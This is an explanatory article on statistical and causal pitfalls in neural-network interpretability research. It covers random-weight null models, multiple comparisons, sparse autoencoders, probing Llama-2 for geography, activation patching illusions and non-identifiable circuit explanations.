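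Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated some direction or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single units, but in only 4 of 29 random selections. They also saw a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen at random, which weakens the evidence that the units have meanings. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

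The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble one another, but the direction need not represent what they have in common. Similarly, the people who live furthest to the north-east are Alsatians in France and Catalans in Spain.

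Some directions did keep part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent along a unit's direction. This happened for 27 per cent of unit-word pairs in the novels, and for 7.4 per cent in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their random directions are also a useful comparison, because an interpretation means little if a random direction yields one just as easily.

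### Many comparisons

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so the signal in some of them matched the photographs by chance.

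Interpretability researchers can also mistake chance correlations for information inside a model. BERT's 12 layers have 768 units each, or 9,216 in total. If a researcher tests every unit for a correlation with some property and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, she should expect about 460 hits even if no unit is related to the property. Anyone who searches the features of a fluid model for one that tracks a vortex has the same problem.

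*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the experiment, replacing the fish with a neural network. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested the main directions of variation in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, although the network had learned nothing about films or language. A simple probe on the same activations also scored above chance.

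The correlations can easily be corrected for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, which gives about 0.000005 for BERT's 9,216 units. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The team deliberately made no such correction and does not expect the correlations to survive one, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss.

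### Structure already present in the input

A probe can detect sentiment even in a network with random weights. Such a network consistently turns "wonderful" into one list of numbers and "terrible" into another, so the probe can learn which numbers tend to come with positive reviews, much as it could from the words themselves. The information was already in the input, and the random layers passed it on in scrambled form. If a probe finds sentiment in a trained network, some or all of its success may likewise come from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

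The remedy is to compare the trained network with a null model, a system that researchers know to lack the mechanism in question. The *Dead Salmons* team turned this into a formal test. Let $T$ be the probe's score on the trained network, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ its scores on $B$ networks with random weights. The estimated probability of a score at least as high as $T$ without the mechanism is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}.$$

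If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, $\hat p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 random networks can bring it below 0.05.

The team applied the test to trained BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every trained layer clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The team warn that the other layers don't necessarily lack information about parts of speech, because the test measures what the trained layers add. Much of that information is already available from the token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with, and survives a pass through random layers.

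Random weights are only one possible null model. The team propose several, which answer different questions:

| Null model | What a comparison with it tests |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights throughout | Whether training made a difference |
| The same network with one block of layers reset | Whether training that block made a difference |
| A random rotation of the activations | Whether the result depends on particular units |
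| A checkpoint from partway through training | Whether later training made a difference |
| The original activations with shuffled labels | Whether the probe can fit labels without any pattern |

A linear probe can undo a rotation of a model's activations, so rotating them is a poor test of a linear probe but a sensible test of claims about single units.

The team distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail. The first is estimation error, which comes from limited data, random seeds and uncorrected multiple tests. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a straight line in activations that form a circle. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what she claims, as when she shows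 that a property can be decoded from a network and presents this as evidence that the network computes it.

The random BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null models catch many mismatches, but the team regard non-identifiability as the deeper problem. They call a comparison with random networks a low bar, which seems right. If a result is no stronger than it would be in a random network, there is no reason to attribute the structure to training. Even a stronger result may still rest on a correlate.

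### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders may still be exposed to these problems, even though nobody tells them which property to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature. Heap and colleagues then marked tokens in new passages, and Llama used the explanation to judge which tokens were correctly marked as activating the feature.

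In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the explanations of features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred. This suggests that as long as a token always starts with the same embedding, even random layers give it a recognisable pattern of activations, and the autoencoder can assign a feature to it. One feature in a randomised network responded to "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and the name of the Starkville orchestra. An untrained network had a feature for "trainers" that covered both coaches and shoes.

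Features of this kind are easy to explain, so they score well. But Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the random networks, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks the spread grew in later layers. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that the features reflect something the network learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

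Some earlier results look more favourable to autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random transformers with one layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where a rare word often matches a rare concept. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare, so single tokens may be a much poorer guide to it.

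In a later experiment, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed those parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained only the rest. On activations from real language models, these partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of feature interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when single features served as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's output.

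Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some of which occurred much more often than others. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71 per cent of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them frequent ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features. To support premise 2, a researcher needs evidence about the specific feature she makes a claim about, such as how it behaves on several datasets and evidence that a random network has no equally good counterpart.

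### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama-2 models encode where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. On places not used to train the probes, the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.911, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The $R^2$ was 0.835 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.359 for places within New York City.

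The probes are linear, and a more powerful probe with a hidden layer raised the score for world places only from 0.911 to 0.926. A linear probe can still memorise a lot, since for this model it has 8,192 weights per coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained much smaller probes on only the main directions of variation in the activations. As they added directions, the probes recovered the order of the places well before their exact coordinates. Making many comparisons is unlikely to produce such a close fit by chance across thousands of held-out places.

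Country membership is a much more serious confounder. Suppose the model contains no map, only a feature for being in France, another for being in Kenya, and so on. A probe can multiply the French feature by 47 and the Kenyan one by 0, which places every French town at 47 degrees north and every Kenyan town on the equator. With one such number for each country, it will produce a decent world map. The geography would then be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates it was trained on.

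To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on places from every country but one, then applied them to the missing country. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving the country out of training raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. A probe built only from separate country features should have done about as badly as chance, so this version of the objection fails. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right spot.

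Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of broader features could produce the same result. For example, a feature for the Iberian peninsula would let a probe place Portugal near Spain without being trained on any Portuguese towns. The same test gave much better results for historical figures, where leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, and worse results for New York, where leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance.

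*Dead Salmons* repeated the experiment on a Pythia model with 160 million weights to check how much of the map was already in the input. It compared the model with 100 versions that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and after the random layers it was still about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among the random versions. So the trained layers add spatial structure, but a good part of the score comes from the tokens in the names.

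Training produced the embeddings in this comparison, so their spatial structure is part of what the model learned from text, even if the later layers did not compute it. The comparison therefore shows where the information arises without reducing the model's geography to an artefact of the probe. The figures also come from a model hundreds of times smaller than the largest Llama-2, so we can't use them to estimate how much the larger model's layers add.

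Probes can therefore decode location from these models, and neither their power nor separate country features can explain this. It is still unclear whether the models represent location as a continuous map or as a hierarchy of regions. Gurnee and Tegmark add that the direction a probe finds may be a combination of simpler features, and that the model may use those features without using the combination.

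## Showing that a model uses the information it holds

A probe can read a town's latitude from Llama-2's activations, but premise 3 also requires the model to use such information to produce its outputs. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes, and the result can still mislead them.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Association is about whether two things occur together, and intervention is about whether changing one changes the other. Counterfactuals are about whether a particular past case would have turned out differently if something had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and stress that evidence from one level does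 not justify a claim at a higher one. The example throughout this section is a direction for positive sentiment in a language model.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 12 activations from labelled film reviews, and it correctly classifies the sentiment of 92 per cent of new reviews. This is evidence of association. It supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model relies on it.

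To intervene, she removes the direction. If $v$ has length 1, she replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

For $v$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $h$ = (5, 10, 2), the total along the direction is 11, and removing it leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 2), whose total is 0. She then adds "Overall, the film was" to the end of each positive review and compares the model's next word with and without the edit. Suppose the average probability of "great" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and removing a random direction barely changes it. She can then conclude that the edit changes the output on prompts like these, but she would need more evidence to claim that she has found the model's only mechanism for sentiment or that the edit would work on restaurant reviews.

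After one direction is removed, a new probe can often detect sentiment along another. In amnesic probing, researchers therefore train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then measure how much worse the model performs its usual task. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show, even roughly, how much the model uses a property. One weakness of amnesic probing is that removing many directions for sentiment may also remove correlated information, such as the film's genre.

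The counterfactual level concerns whether the model would have chosen another word for a particular review if it had registered that review as negative. In this case, the review began "I expected to hate this", and the model continued it with "great". The average effect doesn't show whether that word would have changed, since an average fall of 0.3 could mean 0.3 on every review, or 0.6 on half of them and nothing on the rest. The researcher can run the same review again with the direction reversed, which shows exactly what that edit does. But if the model had registered the review as negative, other activations would probably have differed too, such as one that tracks sarcasm. She needs a causal model of the network's parts to work out which ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional results described in stronger terms.

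Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. In a pilot study of 50 papers with 186 claims, they used language models to compare the level of each method with the level of the wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was stronger than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims, or 47 per cent when the researchers disregarded phrases that may be mere convention. In 12.4 per cent the gap was two levels, typically because someone had trained a probe and written that the model "encodes" the property. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

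These percentages are rough. Agreement among the language models on the wording was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect), and many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read something. Joshi and colleagues say the figures are not a count of false findings. Still, anyone looking for evidence on premise 3 has to check which experiment a paper used to support a verb like "encodes".

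### Criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Requiring that misrepresentation be possible is useful because misrepresentation helps to explain errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a small network with an internal part that registers whether two faces have the same expression. If that part treats two different expressions as the same and the network gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that the network failed because it misrepresented the faces.

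*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not mention them. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes it harder to say anything general about a model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for deciding whether a model has beliefs.

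The requirement that information be used is much harder to drop. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on representation in brains and computers, considers information that a brain area holds in a convenient format but never passes on to other areas. Such information plays no part in producing or explaining the animal's behaviour, so calling it a representation adds nothing.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

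We can apply all three criteria to the best-known feature in a language model, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found this feature in the largest autoencoder, which had about 34 million features.

Whether the feature carries information about the bridge depends on two rates. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the bridge comes up, and specificity is how often the bridge has come up when the feature is active. On sensitivity, Anthropic reports that the feature responds to mentions in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages, as well as to pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. These examples show a wide range, but measuring the rate would require a sample of mentions that includes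 any the feature misses.

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's description for about 1,000 activations. Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples makes people too confident that they understand it.

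The ratings and the objection are compatible. Suppose 100 tokens in a large collection refer to the bridge. The feature is active on 400 tokens, including 90 of those 100. It is strongly active on 80 tokens, all of which refer to the bridge. If we count every activation, sensitivity is 90 per cent but specificity is only 22.5 per cent. If we count only strong activations, sensitivity is 80 per cent and specificity is 100 per cent. Which figures matter depends on whether later layers respond to weak activations, so even the meaning of the feature depends partly on how the model uses it.

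When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This intervention, called steering, shows that the feature can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it to answer ordinary questions about the bridge. To test that, researchers would have to remove the feature while the model answers such questions and see whether the answers get worse.

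Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds strongly to a description of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another red suspension bridge. The feature may be misrepresenting that bridge as the Golden Gate, or correctly representing something broader, such as red suspension bridges. If the model then places the bridge in San Francisco, misrepresentation would explain the mistake. If it correctly answers "Lisbon", it is more plausible that the feature represents something broader.

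Even a model that met all three criteria for this feature might not understand much about the bridge, because a direction that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely would also produce replies about it. To test for the grasp of connections that Grimm describes, researchers could ask the model about the Brooklyn Bridge and replace the Brooklyn Bridge feature with the Golden Gate one. If the model grasps these connections, its answers about the city and the time zone should change, while its answer about the country should stay the same. Researchers have run similar experiments on the representation of the board in a model trained on Othello games.

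### Activations outside their normal range

Steering often requires large changes to a model's activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. The later layers then receive values that no real input produces, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally behaves.

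Patching can cause the same problem without any amplification. Suppose that a network's two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding average differences, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace.

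They constructed a tiny network to show how this can mislead. We can think of it as a classifier of reviews. Four activations feed into three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative, and a review counts as positive if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Positive reviews have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and negative ones (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The average positive review minus the average negative one gives the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the negative reviews makes both of them count as positive:

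| Review | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Positive, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, first kind, with direction added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative, second kind, with direction added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network reclassifies the first kind of negative review as positive only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every real review. The edit turns unit 3 on by setting the fourth activation to −0.5, a value it never has otherwise. A researcher who looked only at the final classification would wrongly think she had found how the network recognises positive reviews. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activations back into the range of real positive reviews, the effect disappeared.

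An edit can push an activation outside its normal range without affecting a claim about the later layers' output, if those layers ignore the part that moved too far. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim, and that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid. An edit can also look harmless on one set of prompts and change the output on another, so they recommend reporting how far the activations moved and testing the edit in several contexts. In a language model with 7 billion weights, they reduced the divergence by penalising edited activations that strayed from natural ones, without making the intervention less successful. A hidden pathway could still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

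### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch only a subspace (one or a few directions) to attribute the effect to a specific feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have the expected effect even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace.

Suppose a network has three activations, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and classifies a review as positive if $b + c$ is above zero. For positive reviews $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, and for negative ones $a = -1$ and $c = -0.5$, while $b$ is always 0. The network therefore classifies reviews by $c$ alone. Although $a$ carries information about sentiment, it has no effect on the classification. Changing $b$ could affect the classification, but $b$ never varies across reviews.

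Now a researcher patches the direction that combines $a$ and $b$ equally. The sum $a + b$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, so giving the negative review the positive value means raising its sum by 2. The patch splits this increase equally between the two activations, so $a$ goes from −1 to 0 and $b$ from 0 to 1. The score is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the network calls the review positive. Patching $a$ alone would not change the score, and neither would patching $b$ alone, since $b$ is 0 in both reviews. The combined patch works because it uses the difference in $a$ to change the dormant $b$.

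In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They say that intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

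The disagreement is narrower than it may sound. Makelov and colleagues don't consider subspace patching inherently unsuitable, and they look for the further evidence needed to show that a patched subspace is faithful to the model. Some of that evidence doesn't depend on the disputed definition. Grant and colleagues point out that a dormant direction doesn't vary across real inputs, so moving along it takes activations outside their natural range. In the example, a researcher could see that $b$ is 1 after the patch and 0 in every real review.

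### Backup components

An ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important component look useless. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score for "great". A second head normally adds nothing, but adds 2.5 when the first head's contribution is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, so that head seems unimportant. The researcher can uncover the backup by ablating both heads, or by holding the second at its original output while ablating the first. In both cases, the score falls by 3.

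Language models often contain several circuits that can produce the same behaviour, as Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. If ablating a component has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. A successful patch shows that a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity. Joshi and colleagues agree, but add that this only partly solves the problem.

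### Latent thoughts that look like reasoning

Aswal and colleagues combined several of these tests on latent reasoning models. Before answering, such a model feeds an activation from the last position back in as the next input, up to six times in these experiments, instead of writing out its intermediate steps. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts, and earlier studies had found apparently meaningful patterns in them. In a model called Coconut, the latent thoughts seemed to represent several possible routes through a graph and gradually narrow to the right one. In another, CODI, researchers could decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the latent thoughts.

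Starting from the small language model GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues trained both kinds of model on arithmetic word problems and on a task that requires following links through a graph. They also trained two controls. The pause model had the same training schedule as Coconut, but used learned tokens instead of feeding each thought into the next. The other kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up its training schedule.

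The patterns were real but not specific to latent reasoning. The pause model gradually narrowed its routes as Coconut did, even though it lacked the feedback that was supposed to explain the narrowing. When the feedback was kept but the schedule was mixed up, the trend reversed. On arithmetic, the pause model's thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again, in per cent:

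| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph task, Coconut does just as well without the thoughts that looked like a search. Another mechanism might have compensated for the missing thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts from one problem into a run on another with a different answer. This did nothing to restore the first problem's answer, while patching activations from the prompt largely restored it. The model apparently solved the graph problems from the prompt rather than through the thoughts that looked like a search.

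Aswal and colleagues did find some influence on the graph task when they amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive. At high strengths, this changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model more often than amplifying random directions did. The researchers conclude that influence is a matter of degree. But they amplified by up to 100 times, far more than the 15 times that already worried Grant and colleagues. The result shows that the thoughts can affect the answer under extreme conditions, but gives little evidence about whether they normally do.

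On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut's accuracy falls by 28 points and CODI's by about 16 without their thoughts, so these models clearly depend on them. But they may not depend on the intermediate results that researchers can read in those thoughts. The pause model's thoughts contained more of those results than CODI's, yet the model was less accurate than CODI and lost only 5 points when its thoughts were removed. With the mixed schedule, Coconut even improved without its thoughts. All these models are small and were trained on one task at a time, so larger ones may use their thoughts differently. To show that a readable intermediate result matters, researchers would have to change only that result, for example from 12 to 15, and check whether the final answer changes to match.

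## When several explanations fit the same model

Premise 4 requires that no rival account fits the evidence equally well. Suppose a researcher changes a network's activations, sees its answers to addition problems change, and proposes an algorithm that accounts for all her results. If a second algorithm accounts for them just as well, she doesn't know which one the network runs. One might be a general method of addition and the other a set of tricks that happens to work for the problems she tried.

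An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. They note that researchers who write about "the circuit" for a behaviour tend to assume there is only one. Different explanations can both be true, since a chess program both searches several moves ahead and multiplies numbers. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they describe the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

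### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons why several explanations may fit the same model. One is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between them. For example, take a logic gate with two inputs, where each input and the output is 0 or 1. Suppose we know only that it outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Four gates fit: AND, OR, a gate that copies the first input and a gate that copies the second. If (1, 0) gives 1, only OR and the gate that copies the first input remain. If (0, 1) also gives 1, the gate is OR.

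When several explanations fit the same model, researchers can gather more evidence. They can also limit the explanations they consider, for example by allowing only small probes. This underspecification mainly affects methods that read activations without changing them, such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient for the same output. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher tests each candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals $X$. $A$ alone, $B$ alone and the two together all pass. She has already tried both possible inputs, so more data of the same kind can't narrow the choice. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves $A$ and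 $B$ tied, because they are interchangeable.

She can distinguish between the explanations with a different intervention. She feeds in $X = 0$ but sets $A$ to 1, and the network outputs 1. If $B$ were the whole circuit, the output would have been 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out $A$ as the whole circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both parts fits the results. In this case she knew which parts to test. In a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other on only some inputs, and *Dead Salmons* describes finding the interventions that separate them as an open problem.

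### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction offers a precise test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables and proposes a map from each variable to the activations that hold it. She then makes matching changes in the algorithm and the network and compares the outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and she thinks that it computes a partial sum first:

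$$s = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = s + c.$$

She believes that a certain group of activations in layer 3 holds $s$. To test this, she picks a base input, (2, 3, 4), with the sum 9, and a source input, (6, 8, 5), with the sum 19. In the source, $s$ is 14. If the algorithm runs on the base input but receives $s = 14$ from the source, it outputs 14 + 4 = 18. She makes the same swap in the network by patching the layer 3 activations from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention, and its result can count against her hypothesis in several ways:

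| Output after the swap | What the patched activations seem to hold |
|---|---|
| 18 | The sum of the first two numbers, as she predicted |
| 15 | The sum of the last two numbers (2 + 13) |
| 19 | Everything the network needs from the source |
| 9 | Nothing that the network uses here |

She repeats this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts:

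$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output}}{\text{all swaps}}.$$

If 188 of 200 swaps turn out as predicted, the accuracy is 94 per cent. The choice of pairs matters because a network that ignored the patched activations would still pass on some of them. With the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (1, 4, 7), for example, the partial sum is 5 in both, so the algorithm predicts no change.

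Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a variable, so in distributed alignment search they train a map from the proposed algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Training rotates the activation space until swapping the values along certain directions between two inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

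A high score supports the tested algorithm but doesn't exclude an incompatible one that nobody has tested. It also may not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the network and the algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

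Méloux and colleagues illustrated the problem with networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched this network for explanations in two ways.

One search started from circuits. It tested every circuit in the network and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with its activations, and found 45,543 labellings, about 536 per circuit. The other search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. It found 159 maps with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

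A second XOR network, which had 59 circuits and 114,230 labellings, helps to explain these numbers. In one of its circuits, a first-layer neuron has a high activation if both inputs are 0, a middling one if exactly one of them is 1, and a low one if both are 1. To read the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. If the threshold is below the middle value, the neuron is a NAND gate, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. If it is above the middle value, the neuron is a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The other neuron in the layer has the same ambiguity. All 24 labellings of this circuit have one NAND and one NOR in this layer, but they differ in which neuron is which and in the gates that follow.

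These labellings differ less than their number might suggest. One could also describe each neuron as counting how many inputs are 1, which covers both readings, so there are several explanations partly because the labellings force graded activations into two values. That can't be the only reason, since different circuits in the same network also compute XOR on their own.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal map, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. The reduction is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to do many things with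 the same neurons.

It is harder to say how common the problem is in realistic networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits, but only in its last few layers, which were again tiny. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two methods of ablation, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

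### Maps that fit any algorithm

A trained map can do too much of the work itself, just as a powerful probe can. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may take any form, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
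- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for most networks in use, although they mention exceptions to the second and third.

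The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. The map rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers, with a separate slot for each variable of the algorithm. The researcher replaces the base run's partial sum with the source run's 14, leaves the base run's 4 in place, and converts the list back into activations. This combination of 14 and 4 may never occur in a normal run, so normal runs don't restrict which activations the map assigns to it. The algorithm's answer is 18, so an unrestricted map can assign activations that make the network answer 18. The swap then succeeds even if the network really adds the last two numbers first.

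Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. So they tried to train flexible maps, using small neural networks that can run in both directions. One task was to say whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that each pair contains two equal objects or each contains two unequal ones. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached more than 80 per cent interchange accuracy.

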